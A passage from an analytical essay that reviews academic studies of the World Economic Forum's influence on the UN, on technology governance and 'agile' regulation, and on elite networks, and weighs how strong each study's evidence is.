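In a study published in the journal *Religación* in November 2025, Graciela Inda and Fiorella Russo, researchers in Mendoza, Argentina, tried to explain how the Forum had built this relationship. They read the Forum's annual reports from 2008 to 2024, the Global Redesign report, UN documents, speeches that three secretaries-general gave at Forum meetings, and work by critics such as the Transnational Institute. They first compiled a timeline, checking the Forum's claims against UN sources, and then analysed the language. The timeline's three turning points are the Global Compact, the Global Redesign Initiative and the 2019 framework.

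Inda and Russo name six strategies in their abstract:

- aligning its language with the UN's around "inclusive globalisation", which promises that open markets and social concern can go together;
- eroding the boundary between the institutions, for instance by recruiting UN officials;
- making its presence in UN settings seem natural, through many joint projects;
- promoting "multidimensional" governance, in which companies and states are partners;
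- supplying the concepts and measurements that officials use;
- simulating deliberation, by presenting the work of invited groups as the outcome of open debate.

Their conclusion adds a seventh, the Forum's habit of tying its own programme to the UN's development goals.

Some of the evidence for this charge is easy to check. Josette Sheeran left her post as head of the World Food Programme in 2012 to become a vice-chair of the Forum. The UN Development Programme has used the Forum's competitiveness index in reports on how digitally advanced countries are. That index relies partly on surveys of business executives, so a government that wants a better score may start to share executives' concerns. This is a plausible route for influence over digital policy, and more concrete than a speech at Davos.

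The claim that deliberation is simulated is harder to establish. The Forum selects its participants and describes the results as dialogue, but "simulation" implies that the discussion changes nothing, and published documents cannot show that. Inda and Russo also picked Forum documents in which terms such as "United Nations" and "global governance" recurred, and they started from the premise that such documents help to reproduce corporate power. A study designed this way can describe a relationship well, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether that relationship is weak.

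The study claims that joint activity rose significantly after 2019, but it lists projects without giving a count for earlier years. Its own history includes many earlier projects, going back to a 1975 agreement with the UN's industrial development agency. It acknowledges that it did not trace the private money that reaches the UN through the Forum or measure the effect of particular initiatives. The study therefore explains how the Forum gained access to the UN, but not what the UN would have done without it.

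### What became of the 2010 proposals

The parts of the redesign that the Forum could carry out alone have fared best. It kept its expert councils and expanded them to about 80 by 2013, though it now has fewer than half as many. It also secured a closer relationship with the UN. Gleckman presents the 2019 framework as a step in carrying out the 2010 plan, a reasonable interpretation, but the framework does not mention the plan.

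Valente considers food and nutrition one of the most advanced trials of the redesign. The initiative had a food programme, which he connects with Scaling Up Nutrition, a partnership whose members include 123 businesses. The World Bank, UNICEF and rich governments had meanwhile weakened the UN's nutrition committee and then withdrawn from it. This is a good example of a mixed body gaining influence at the expense of an intergovernmental one, but not of the Forum's influence. Valente traces the partnership to an idea at the World Bank and to earlier Gates Foundation projects, and governments did much of the damage to the committee.

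The proposals that required other institutions to change have made less progress. The G20 still has no permanent secretariat. A Russian official briefed UN delegations on the G20's plans in April 2013, but according to Gleckman's article for the Carnegie Council, she partly answered one of two questions and then left. His 2023 paper, which catalogues the advances of multistakeholder bodies across the UN, mentions no corporate session of the proposed kind at the WHO, the FAO or UNESCO, and no fragile state that has come under a dual-oversight agency.

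The general idea of multistakeholder governance has spread further than the Forum's specific plans for it. In 2021 Guterres's report *Our Common Agenda* called for nine new multistakeholder groups or activities, by Gleckman's count, and the Transnational Institute and its allies campaigned against a proposed UN body on digital governance that they expected large technology companies to dominate. Gleckman compares passages from recent UN reports with the Forum's 2010 text, and they are similar. But governments had themselves endorsed "multi-stakeholder partnerships" in the 2015 development goals, and similar language was in use at the UN's Johannesburg summit in 2002, eight years before the Forum's report. Showing that the UN drew on the Forum's version in particular would require drafts, correspondence or testimony connecting the Forum's proposals to the UN's, and neither Gleckman nor Inda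 and Russo provide any.

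## The charge that technology policy is being taken out of politics

Gleckman and his allies object to who takes part when governments and companies make policy together. Scholars of technocracy object that ministers may stop seeing a political choice even before then, if they believe that a technology is coming whatever voters think and that only specialists can judge how to handle it. Parliament can then find little to debate, even though it keeps all its powers.

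The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a classic account of this process in 1968. He argued that Western governments had taken responsibility for keeping the economy growing and had begun to treat politics as a matter of fixing faults in the system, which experts can do without asking the public how it wants to live. In his view, scientific and technical progress had also come to look like an independent force to which any sensible government had to adapt.

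Later theorists differed over what makes a government technocratic. Frank Fischer, an American political scientist, described technocracy in 1990 as rule by trained experts, based on their knowledge and their positions in powerful political and economic institutions. The sociologist Miguel Centeno, who studied Mexico's governing economists, thought the main sign was that a state elite and its allies impose a single way of thinking about policy and exclude others. In 2017, Daniele Caramani argued that technocracy and populism both assume society has a single common interest, which populists find in the people's will and technocrats in expert reasoning. In his account, both leave little role for parties that represent competing interests.

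The British political scientist Colin Hay has pointed out that an issue can leave politics in several ways. A government can hand it to an unelected body, or people can come to see it as a private matter for each household or as something nobody can change. The Forum's critics see elements of all three in its work on technology.

### How a prediction becomes a policy

Critics say the Forum's writers describe a technological future as certain, which leaves governments only technical choices about how to adapt well. The argument continues that the people who understand the technology best should guide those choices, and that they mostly work for the companies that own it. No Forum publication sets the argument out in this form. The critics assemble it from several texts, and some parts have better support than others.

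Schwab (2016), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, dates this revolution to the turn of the century and distinguishes it from the computer revolution by its speed, its breadth and its effect on whole systems. The spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, he writes, while the internet spread across the globe in less than a decade. He expects "momentous change throughout the world – inevitably so", and says that governments' ability to adapt "will determine their survival". But according to *The Vision of “Industrie 4.0” in the Making*, Germany's earlier version, "Industrie 4.0", owed much to deliberate agenda-building by influential actors. That gives some reason to doubt that the change is inevitable.

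Schwab's book also contains the best reply to its critics. He insists that technology "is not an exogenous force over which we have no control", and he wants people to shape it. He is also blunt about who gains, which suggests that he was not trying to hide conflicts of interest. He says the great beneficiaries are innovators, investors and shareholders, and he thinks this helps to explain why so many workers feel disillusioned. The three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 employed 1.2 million people, whereas the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014 had roughly the same revenue with 137,000.

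His remedies are less political than his diagnosis. One of his two main worries is that the world lacks a "consistent, positive and common narrative" about the revolution, without which there could be a "popular backlash". In a democracy, though, a backlash is one way people refuse something, and parties normally compete over the narrative. He asks for "more space for stillness" before important decisions, but wants this reflection to make as much room as possible for innovation. He also reports that leaders in government, business and civil society "share the same overarching goal" of rules that let innovation thrive while minimising its risks. This is very close to the single common interest that Caramani describes. Almost anyone could accept the goal, because it leaves open how much risk is tolerable and whose jobs or data are at stake.

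"Quasi-determinism", a term from *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?* (2019), is a fair name for this outlook. The paper argues that nobody sets out to defend the idea that technology determines history, but the literature on the revolution still produces anxiety, passivity and complacency.

*From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, a chapter that Forum staff Mergenthale, Landale and Guthrie wrote for a United Nations publication, goes further in treating political matters as technical ones. It recommends the Forum's online research platform to civil servants, especially in developing countries, for its "clear insight" into how to interpret and resolve global challenges. As an example of good analysis, it advises responding to the rise of populism by tackling underlying causes such as inequality "rather than the symptom". Many populist voters would welcome less inequality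 but might object to having their vote described as a symptom.

The chapter also credits India's biometric identity programme, which enrolled more than a billion people, with directly achieving one of the UN's development targets. Indians had argued for years about the programme's effect on privacy, and about poor people who lost benefits when the system failed to recognise them. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the programme but struck down a provision that let private companies use it. The example omits these disputes and the ruling, although the authors write elsewhere in the chapter that governments working with technology companies must safeguard human rights.

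### From software to government

Agile governance is the Forum's answer to the speed that Schwab describes. The idea comes from software development, where teams release a product early, watch how people use it and keep revising it. In 2015 one of the Forum's expert councils proposed that governments work similarly. The proposal's four principles were outcomes over rules, responding to change over following a plan, participation over control, and self-organisation over centralisation.

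Of the 18 council members that Mergenthale and colleagues list, twelve worked for companies or a business association, five for universities and similar institutions, and one for a public authority, the European Commission. The chair, Victoria Espinel, headed BSA, which the World Economic Forum's *BSA* describes as the leading advocate for the software industry before governments. The council advised governments to work more like software developers. That advice may still be good, but the companies that governments would be regulating had a large part in writing it.

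The World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018) defines agile governance as policymaking that is adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable, and that "acknowledges that policy development is no longer limited to governments". The word "acknowledges" presents a proposal as a fact. Gleckman would say that governments can still decide how far to share policymaking, but a World Economic Forum article launching the initiative (2018) described them as already accepting "a new normal of governance beyond government".

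A longer version of the definition adds that agile governance should contribute to "actual or perceived end-user value". This standard suits an app better than it suits public rules. A dissatisfied user can delete an app, but a citizen cannot opt out of a rule on facial recognition in the street, and may care a great deal about products she never uses.

Schwab made a serious argument for hurrying in the World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade* (2018). He pointed out that the world took more than a decade to develop a collective response to climate change, and warned that a similar delay over new technology would mean losing the chance to influence how it develops. This supports acting early, which an elected government could do by banning a product as well as by testing it. The co-chairs of the Forum's council on agile governance drew a narrower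 conclusion when they wrote for the World Economic Forum (2019) that "agile is not a luxury but a necessity", though they did ask which groups a new technology affects and how to bring them into the decision.

### Who gains from fewer inspections

The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) is a toolkit for regulators, prepared with the British government. It is cautious in many ways, asking regulators to be open, proportionate and fair, and admitting that many of the techniques are too new to recommend with confidence. On self-regulation, however, it argues that companies know more than regulators and that industry is therefore "typically better placed to manage the risks" of innovation. The toolkit recognises that being able to reduce a risk does not give a company a reason to do so, and adds that governments may need "a credible threat of regulation"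 where a company's interests and the public's diverge.

One of their suggestions is "earned recognition", in which a regulator reduces reporting or inspection for companies that join a self-regulation scheme. Suppose companies selling software to screen job applicants write a code of practice, and the regulator agrees to audit those who sign it every four years instead of every year. The companies save money, and the regulator can send its inspectors to firms it considers riskier, which may protect the public better overall. But if the code is weak, a biased program could go on rejecting job applicants for three more years before anyone checks it. Smaller competitors must either accept a code that their larger rivals wrote or face more inspections.

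The toolkit tells regulators to make sure that companies in a scheme are less likely to break the rules, "ideally by gathering data on this". Much of that data would come from the reports and inspections that the regulator is cutting back. Data also cannot determine how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable for a given saving. A trade union and a software company could agree on every figure and still want different rules, and elected politicians are supposed to settle such disagreements.

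The authors see part of the danger, warning that regulators may end up serving the industry and that citizens may find industry's own rules harder to scrutinise than laws. But when they advise regulators to seek out under-represented views, their examples are start-ups and small businesses, though they also mention future citizens.

### Denmark and the fixed future

Kasper Schiølin, a researcher in science and technology studies, examined the idea of an inevitable revolution in a 2020 article. He read the Forum's original publications and then traced the idea's reception in Denmark, one of several countries whose institutions adopted it. He called what he found "future essentialism". People who talk this way treat the future as fixed and use it to tell others how to behave now. *The Rise of Tech Ethics* quotes his description of this fixed future as a "disciplining moral guideline in an otherwise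 messy and uncertain world".

Schiølin identified three rhetorical strategies. The first sets pessimism against optimism, as when Schwab writes that there has never been a time of greater promise or peril. The second, "epochalism", announces a new age, which makes past experience look like a poor guide. The third presents change as inevitable, which removes the option of refusing it. Together they leave an audience afraid of falling behind and hopeful about catching up, but with no obvious way to question whether it wants the change.

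His method suits a study of rhetoric and its reception, but it cannot show what Danish policy would have been without the Forum. Later evidence also suggests that the rhetoric's influence was limited. *The need for speed* examines Denmark's official policy papers on digitalisation from 2015 to 2020. Talk of inevitability was prominent until mid-2018. After that, the papers gave more weight to non-economic values, and officials began to write about influencing technological development instead of adapting to it. This finding is compatible with Schiølin's concept, which describes a way of talking, but it makes the stronger claim that such talk locks a country into one course look doubtful.

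The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" can also leave room for debate. In *Science and Tech for Humanity*, Jasanoff, McGonigle and Stevens use the phrase but reject technological determinism. They treat the revolution as a set of relationships between citizens, technologies and governance structures, and argue that these relationships raise questions for democratic governance.

### Turning public problems into consumers' duties

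In *Creating the Responsible Consumer*, the marketing scholars Giesler and Veresiu (2014) studied how public problems can become the responsibility of individual consumers. They followed problem-solving initiatives at Davos over time, as Giesler explained in the *Journal of Cultural Economy* (2014). In their account, these initiatives helped create four kinds of responsible consumer: the green, the health-conscious, the financially literate, and the poor consumer whom companies serve at the "bottom of the pyramid".

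Giesler and Veresiu describe the process in four stages. Personalisation recasts a social problem as the result of individual choices. Authorisation uses expert knowledge to support the idea that individuals should solve it. In capabilisation, companies supply products and services for doing so. Transformation follows when people accept the new role and judge themselves by it. With climate change, for example, attention might move from limits on emissions to each buyer's carbon footprint. Experts then endorse the footprint as a measure, shops stock greener goods, and customers feel guilty about buying the wrong ones. According to YFile, the news site of Giesler's university, the process shifts responsibility from governments and corporations to consumers, with significant personal and social harm.

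Schwab's book, published two years after the study, only partly fits the pattern. He lists four ways technology could help the environment: tracking materials and energy, giving citizens better information about companies, changing citizens' behaviour, and new business models. His example of changed behaviour is OPower, a company that compares people's electricity use with that of their peers to coax them into using less. None of the four is a tax or a legal limit, but most would need companies, and not only consumers, to act.

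Such ideas can be seen spreading at Davos, but they did not necessarily start there. Green shopping guides were already popular in Britain in the late 1980s. An essay on the same theme, openDemocracy's *Responsible consumption and moral-industrial complex*, presents the Forum as the most visible face of a "global government of competence and ethics". "Government" is too strong a word, since the Forum works here mainly by persuasion and example. Privacy notices are a parallel in digital policy, because they leave each user to refuse tracking site by site, but Giesler and Veresiu did not include them among their cases.

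### Artificial intelligence as destiny

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies similar ideas to artificial intelligence. It analyses statements and documents from leading promoters of artificial general intelligence, a system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. The promoters are vague about what the term covers, when such a system will arrive and how it will affect the economy. Because their promises concern a distant and undefined future, nobody can check them now, and they continue to attract money and attention. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that this hype displaces democratic oversight, makes regulation look obsolete and presents private companies as the rightful stewards of technology.

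The paper relies partly on doubts about whether such systems are feasible, and the rapid progress of AI has weakened that part. The political argument does not depend on those doubts, because even an accurate forecast leaves open who should own a technology, who should benefit from it and which uses the law should forbid. *The Rise of Tech Ethics* adds that even ethical commitments can close off such questions, if companies use them to reassure people about a product before anyone has asked whether they want it.

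This criticism does not quite fit the Forum. Belsunces Gonçalves is writing about people who reject democratic regulation of technology, whereas Schwab thinks governments "have never been more necessary". The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on the Future of Technology Policy* lists a November 2023 article in favour of an agile approach to regulating AI, which still assumes some regulation. People who make much the same prediction can therefore call for either no rules or flexible ones. Critics who concentrate on the prediction may miss the more important disagreement about who writes the rules.

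### Technocrats or plutocrats?

Many people at Davos are experts in running companies and know little about the subjects they discuss. "Plutocracy", meaning rule by the wealthy, may seem a better word for their influence than "technocracy". Under Centeno's definition of technocracy, most chief executives would count only as allies of a state elite. Fischer's definition fits them better because it links expert power to positions in economic institutions, though he still has trained experts in mind.

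The same system can be both a plutocracy and a technocracy, since the first word describes who has power and the second how they justify it. Which word applies varies between documents. Business dominated the council behind the 2015 principles, so the charge of corporate capture fits better there than the charge of technocracy. "Plutocracy" fits the World Economic Forum's 2020 toolkit poorly, because more than half of its 29 named contributors worked for governments, regulators or the OECD, while Facebook, IBM and Deloitte had one each.

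Officials can favour business even when no executives are involved. *Repudiating the Fourth Industrial Revolution Discourse*, an analysis of high-level national and intergovernmental strategies, found that the idea of the revolution tends to favour business. A list of contributors is therefore only a rough guide to whose interests a document serves.

### What regulators need to know

Regulators need technical knowledge, and many lack it. Brookings' *A blueprint for technology governance in the post-pandemic world* gives this lack as one reason the move to agile regulation will be difficult. Habermas would not have disputed the need for such knowledge. He favoured a continuing exchange in which experts explain what is possible, politicians explain what people want, and the public discusses both.

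Engineers can measure how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people, but how many innocent people the police may stop to catch one suspect is a political question. The technical and political questions are hard to separate in practice, because engineers choose whose faces to test the system on, and a low average error rate can hide a much higher one for a minority. A regulator with its own engineers has a good chance of noticing this, while one that depends on the manufacturer may never learn that there was a choice. The need for expertise is therefore a good reason to fund more of it in public agencies.

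### Who can reopen a rule

Agile rules could be more democratic than the ones they replace. When a parliament legislates on a technology only once in a generation, today's voters live under an earlier majority's choices. The toolkit cites an analysis by Deloitte, a consulting firm, which found that 67 per cent of current sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations had never been edited. The toolkit suggests review clauses, which require a government to re-examine a rule, and sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it. Either can force onto the agenda a neglected subject that a nondecision would keep off it.

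The effect of reopening a law depends largely on who can use the opportunity. A sunset clause in a privacy law helps companies that dislike the law, because they only have to block its renewal, and a sunset clause in a law that lets the police scan faces helps civil liberties groups for the same reason. Frequent revision also favours organisations with permanent staff, because a software company can send someone to every consultation while a tenants' association might manage only one.

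Italy's "right to innovate", introduced in 2020, lets companies, start-ups, universities and research bodies ask the government to suspend a rule for a limited time so that they can try something new. The toolkit describes no matching right for people who want to test a stricter rule. San Francisco's trial of shared electric scooters gave the public more control over the process, because the city's elected supervisors passed the legislation that allowed it, and the transport agency published how it made its decisions and judged the results.

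Mergenthale and colleagues accept that technology companies "do not have a political mandate". They also mention citizens' juries and deliberative polls as ways to bring more perspectives into policy. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public discusses an issue before giving its views. A government that wanted flexible rules without taking them out of politics could let a citizens' jury demand a review of a rule at least as easily as a company can seek an exemption from it.

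## How sociologists explain influence without formal authority

Most of the Forum's critics assume that officials listen to it. Sociologists and political economists have tried to explain why officials would, since no minister has to attend its meetings or read its toolkits. Some think the Forum creates influence that would not otherwise exist. Others think it mostly reflects existing power, in which case reforming the Forum would change very little.

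### Fieldwork outside the fence

Garsten and Sörbom, an anthropologist and a sociologist from Stockholm, first went to Davos in January 2011 without an invitation. They had arranged to meet a participant for lunch inside the security fence, and a guard eventually let them in, but only as far as the pizzeria. They returned in the next two years and also followed the Forum to Dubai, Istanbul and Cape Town. When staff kept them out of the sessions, they talked to participants, drivers, bartenders and journalists in lobbies and hotel bars. A later article, *His Master's Voice?* (Garsten and Sörbom, 2019), also draws on about 35 recorded interviews with staff at the Forum's headquarters. Everyone except Schwab appears under a pseudonym, so other researchers would find the stories hard to check.

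*Discretionary Governance* names the Forum's method with a term that plays on two senses of "discretion". The Forum's staff use their own judgement about whom to invite and what to discuss, and everyone involved is discreet about what follows. Established democratic controls apply to neither practice. The paper identifies selection, secrecy and status as the method's key components.

The Forum can spend a year checking a potential guest's education, career, expertise and references. It reconsiders its invitations every year, so guests who enjoy being there have a reason to stay useful. In Dubai in 2012 the researchers had lunch with a British academic who had been attending the Forum's expert meetings there for five years. He still hoped for an invitation to Davos, although he had skipped the first plenary to go swimming and could not say what, if anything, the meetings achieved.

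Closed meetings make invitations scarcer and conversation franker. Participants attend as individuals and do not formally represent their company or country. The Chatham House Rule covers the expert councils as well as the meetings, so readers of a council's booklet cannot tell whether a professor or an oil executive suggested a particular recommendation.

Guests gain status in return, and the researchers experienced some of this themselves. After they had lunch in a Davos café with the head of a business association, the waiters kept a table for them for days, although they had never booked one. According to PCMA's *The Trouble With Davos*, an events-industry article, the organisers also ranked delegates by number and could identify from their badges which ones were due VIP treatment.

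These practices reinforce one another. Famous guests lend the Forum prestige, which makes its invitations desirable, and people who want another invitation are inclined to take up the issues it presents. Garsten and Sörbom call this seduction and compare it to soft power, the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for the ability to get others to want what you want.

Garsten and Sörbom call the Forum's mandate fragile because the Forum has authority only while others recognise it, and it has to keep earning that recognition. If heads of government stopped coming to Davos, chief executives would have less reason to pay to attend, and the next invitation would be worth less to everybody. In *Magical formulae for market futures*, they nevertheless rank the Forum among the primary global agenda-setting organisations.

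Their fieldwork is strong evidence of how the Forum attracts people, but much weaker evidence of what those people do when they get home. The academic in Dubai may have been absorbing an agenda without noticing, or he may have been right to wonder whether much happened there. Comparing officials who attend every year with similar officials who were never invited would help show which. If the uninvited officials adopt the Forum's ideas just as readily, selection, secrecy and status cannot explain much of that adoption.

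### A broker with interests of its own

Garsten and Sörbom found that Forum staff choose the themes, the moderators and even the funders, and that no funder may speak in the Forum's name. They therefore reject the simpler explanation that companies pay the Forum to repeat their views. One manager described the companies as subscribers "to an agenda that is not set by them". The companies confirm this with some irritation. An executive at a consultancy that had long funded the Forum complained that his firm could bring only four people to Davos and that he was still outside the inner circles.

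The Forum has a practical reason to keep its distance from the companies that fund it. A manager told Garsten and Sörbom that the Forum did not intend to be a kind of chamber of commerce, and if it became one, political leaders would have less reason to come. It therefore uses the companies' money and prestige to build a position of its own. Garsten and Sörbom compare it to the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's *bricoleur*, a handyman who makes do with whatever is available.

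Companies can still use the Forum in several ways. They do business with one another at its events. A company may also run one of the Forum's projects and assign an employee to write the report, though the text has to satisfy both the project group and the Forum. An informant at headquarters said that a government official who wanted to rebuild a country's telecoms network could ask the Forum for help, and it would arrange meetings with suitable chief executives. The subtlest method is "deep lobbying", which tries to change how people think about an issue rather than press for a particular decision.

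Garsten and Sörbom saw this happen with the Arctic. The Forum had set up an expert council on the region, and in 2012 the researchers met one of its leading members, an executive at a management firm whom they call Dieter Weiss. He admitted he had known little about the Arctic before joining. His company took part mainly because most of its customers and competitors did, and he thought there was "an unlimited amount of money to be made here". The council considered it a problem that nobody legally owned parts of the region, because this meant businesses could not claim them.

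At a closed lunch in Davos, a prime minister told companies about possible alternative conventions for the Arctic. Chief executives discussed guidelines for companies, which the Forum might lead. One guest argued that leaving the oil unused would cost more in the long run than using it, and a scientist tried to interest the others in the environmental consequences. The researchers say nobody was lobbying for a specific decision, and they do not trace any later Arctic rule to the lunch.

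Staff would like the Forum to have views of its own, but the finding that it does is credible because funders, who wish it didn't, also report it. The Arctic council suggests, however, that this independence may not change much. The Forum created the council on its own initiative, yet the council still treated the lack of property that businesses could claim as a problem to solve. A better test would be an open conflict, such as a Forum report that recommended strict limits on the use of personal data against the wishes of the online platforms that help fund the Forum.

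### How business power becomes authority

Weiss sat on the Arctic council as an expert although, by his own account, he knew little about the Arctic when he arrived. *Constructing business authority in global governance* (Calmettes and Pfister, 2025) offers a theory that could explain this. Calmettes and Pfister ask why governments accept profit-seeking companies as leaders in public affairs. They define authority as power that others consider legitimate. Money and technology give companies power, but to gain authority, companies must persuade people that they are working for the public good.

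They take their terms from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A field is an area of activity, such as health or trade, in which people compete for recognition, and capital is whatever gives them power there. Economic capital is money and property, social capital is membership of useful networks, and cultural capital includes knowledge, taste, qualifications and reputation. Any of these becomes symbolic capital when other people take it for plain competence. For example, employers may think a graduate of an expensive school is naturally gifted because they notice the graduate's polish but overlook the schooling that helped produce it. Bourdieu thought that the origins of cultural capital were particularly hard to see.

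According to Calmettes and Pfister, the Forum has a great deal of cultural capital and shares it with its corporate partners. An executive who appears at Davos alongside Nobel laureates and royalty begins to look like a statesman. They also treat the Global Compact, which followed Annan's 1999 speech at Davos, as a sort of certificate of official recognition from the UN. The Forum's reports and indices also add to its authority. The World Bank has called its competitiveness index "highly comprehensive", and governments use it in their own documents. Authority gained in one field can carry over into others, partly because consulting firms adapt the Forum's ideas for each.

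The Fourth Industrial Revolution is their main example from technology, since talk of inevitable change favours the companies that own the data and the computing power. Schwab's book on the subject has about 23,000 citations and has appeared in 30 languages. To show that public bodies have taken up the phrase, Calmettes and Pfister cite three documents:

- the declaration from the 2018 Johannesburg summit of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa);
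- the World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report* of the same year;
- the UN report *Our Common Agenda*, from 2021.

Strikingly, one expression appealed to three very different organisations. Calmettes and Pfister go further and say that states and international organisations rely on Schwab's concept to justify their policies. They cite documents in footnotes but do not quote the passages or identify a policy justified this way.

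They also claim more than the evidence supports in other parts of the argument. They write that by creating the Global Compact at Davos, the UN recognised the Forum as a designer of governance, but the UN designed the compact itself. They concede that Schwab's legacy "is not made explicit" in the later UN initiatives they mention. Their examples of business authority include private accounting standards and governments' reliance on the consultancy McKinsey, and they accept that each has its own history.

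The theory depends on what officials believe, and public documents are weak evidence of that. A government may quote the competitiveness index because it trusts the Forum, or because investors read the index. Private correspondence showing that officials used the index for publicity while doubting its value would count against the theory. So would evidence that companies gained just as much authority in fields the Forum had ignored, or gained it before the Forum's ideas spread.

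### Graz and the social myth

Opinions of the Forum's power tend to depend on how close people are to it. *Le Monde diplomatique*, a French monthly critical of globalisation, called Davos the meeting place of the masters of the world, while the financier George Soros, a regular guest, called it a "big cocktail party". Graz (2003), in *How Powerful are Transnational Elite Clubs?*, doubted that looking for proof would settle the question, because such clubs work through informal channels that rarely lead visibly to a formal decision. He therefore assumed that they have considerable power and asked what limits it.

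Graz's central idea comes from Georges Sorel, a French thinker who argued in 1906 that the prospect of a general strike gave workers a common purpose. Sorel called this a social myth. A social myth, which need not be false, divides society into two camps and gives people in one of them the will to act together. Graz thought Davos did the same for people at the top. For several days it confines them to a remote Alpine resort with little to do except ski and meet one another, while everybody else stays outside. They can come to feel that they share responsibility for the world's future.

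Graz also used archives and interviews to examine the Forum's account of its own origins, in which Schwab started it on his own initiative and at his own risk. In 1969 Schwab had joined the Centre d'Etudes Industrielles, a Geneva business school founded by the aluminium company Alcan. As a junior staff member, he was asked to prepare the school's 25th anniversary, and he suggested a large conference instead of a dinner. The school's reputation attracted the speakers. But in June 1970 its director agreed to a letter that gave all rights in the event to a private company Schwab had set up with an associate. The first Davos meeting therefore owed a lot to an established institution, even if it was Schwab who saw its potential.

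In Graz's view, the separation that gives Davos its energy also limits its influence. Guests may agree on what the world needs, but lasting change has to pass through parliaments, governments and courts, which answer to people outside the club. Letting in more of those people would weaken the sense of exclusive community. The Forum faced this problem in 2001, when it invited about 30 campaign group leaders. They denounced the treatment of demonstrators and set conditions for returning, and most either received no invitation the next year or declined it. Greenpeace declined its invitation after learning that its representatives could not attend meetings of a task force to which they officially belonged.

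Growth also caused problems. The number of participants rose from under 1,000 to more than 3,000, and prearranged appointments crowded out chance meetings. Security cost a few hundred thousand Swiss francs in 1997 and around 15 million in 2003, when Swiss taxpayers covered nearly all of it.

The Forum responded by setting up small groups to draft proposals, which Graz calls "hegemonic workshops". Its showpiece was the Digital Divide Task Force, which presented a plan for including poor countries in the digital economy to the 2000 summit of leading economies in Okinawa. Graz did not expect much from such groups. One young leader involved in them complained of "too much ego" and advised against sharing information. Graz does not follow the Okinawa plan beyond the summit, so his best digital example does not show whether governments used the plan.

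He sent a questionnaire to 715 business participants, and the Forum's director general then told him to stop contacting its members. So few replied that he drew no statistics from the answers.

His forecast was only partly right. He believed the Forum's future was at risk, but it recovered and grew. Its total income was 63 million Swiss francs in 2000–01, and Calmettes and Pfister put its membership and partnership contributions alone at $270 million for 2021–22. He was right that the more influence people attributed to the Forum, the harder it would have to work to look legitimate.

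Graz's main argument may not fit the digital economy well. Companies that own the networks and platforms can agree on a common standard and apply it to millions of users without waiting for a law. If Davos regularly produced such agreements, the Forum would need public institutions less than he supposed.

### Theories of a transnational capitalist class

Graz built on the work of scholars who think that large companies have produced a ruling class no longer tied to any one country. The sociologist Leslie Sklair includes the executives of global companies in this class, along with the officials, professionals and media owners who share their outlook. In a passage that Graz quotes, Sklair writes that globalisation "does not just happen", because identifiable people organise and defend it. Another sociologist, William Robinson, argues that this class governs through a loose network of national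 governments and international bodies.

In these theories, clubs help competing companies coordinate. Each company would like rules that hurt its rivals, but regular meetings help their leaders recognise common interests, such as open markets, and present them as good for everybody. The political economist Kees van der Pijl called the Forum "a true International of capital" for this reason. Stephen Gill, who studied a similar club, the Trilateral Commission, was more careful. He wrote that such groups "are not shadow governments of plutocrats" and described them as places where members of the elite get to know and influence each other.

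Campaigners make the argument more bluntly. In the Transnational Institute primer *Who does the World Economic Forum really represent?*, the political scientist Susan George calls the "Davos Class" nomadic, powerful and interchangeable, the last term implying that it hardly matters which individuals attend.

The most systematic evidence comes from network studies such as William Carroll's, which map the people who connect large companies with policy groups. Someone who sits on the boards of two companies and a policy group gives all three a channel for exchanging ideas. Garsten and Sörbom accept that this research has established the links, but they object that Sklair, Carroll and others assume influence runs only from the company that pays to the organisation that receives. They call this reasoning "guilt-by-association". A map of connections shows who could have coordinated, but finding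 out what passed between them takes further research.

The young leaders Graz described each tried to use a joint project to raise their own profile, and showed little of the solidarity the theory predicts. Technology policy could be a better test, because companies often want opposite things. For instance, a telecoms operator may want online platforms to pay for the traffic they create, which the platforms will resist. If companies connected through the Forum fought each other over such rules as often as unconnected companies did, that would be some evidence that the network is only a social circle.

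Song and Cheng (2025), in *A Political Economy Critique of the Globalizing Impact of the World Economic Forum*, argue from a Marxist position that the Forum cannot solve the problems it discusses. They use the geographer David Harvey's idea of a "spatio-temporal fix", in which companies with more capital than they can invest profitably move some of it to new countries or tie it up in long-term projects. This postpones a crisis without removing its cause. Song and Cheng think the Forum helps large companies to organise this.

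Their own contribution is the concept of "expectation rent-seeking". In ordinary rent-seeking, a company spends money on domestic politics to obtain a privilege, such as a monopoly. In expectation rent-seeking, it pays an international body to shape what governments and investors expect of the future, hoping their decisions will later protect its profits. The concept helps explain why a technology company might pay for years of discussion about the digital economy that lead to no immediate sale.

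They support the argument with a long history of capitalism and a list of crises that the Forum failed to prevent, from the oil shock of the 1970s to the European debt crisis. But no conference could have prevented all of those, and governments and central banks failed too. Because they take every crisis as confirmation of their theory, they need to specify what success would look like. They also claim both that the Forum's initiatives made crises more destructive and that the Forum partly relieved their effects. They say that trade unions have no representatives at the annual meetings, but Graz found that five or six union leaders regularly attended. They end by praising the BRICS group and China's Belt and Road Initiative as truly equal cooperation, without asking whether either is any better at preventing crises.

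### If the Forum closed

If the Forum shut down, a class theorist would expect another club to replace it, because the companies involved would still be rich and would still need to coordinate. Class theorists see the Forum mainly as a result of corporate power, though van der Pijl and Gill think that such clubs also strengthen the class that uses them.

Garsten and Sörbom, in *Think tanks as policy brokers in partially organized fields* (2014), treat the Forum as a broker. Closing it would break up a network that its staff had spent decades building and that a rival could not copy quickly. Calmettes and Pfister come closest to treating the Forum as a cause. They believe its ideas made business leadership respectable, but they add that globalisation and new technology had already strengthened companies. If the Forum closed, Graz would expect elites to lose some of their energy and sense of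 purpose, and public institutions to go on much as before.

The pandemic created conditions close to this experiment, since the usual January gathering in Davos did not take place in 2021 or 2022. But most other international meetings had also stopped or moved online, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of losing Davos.

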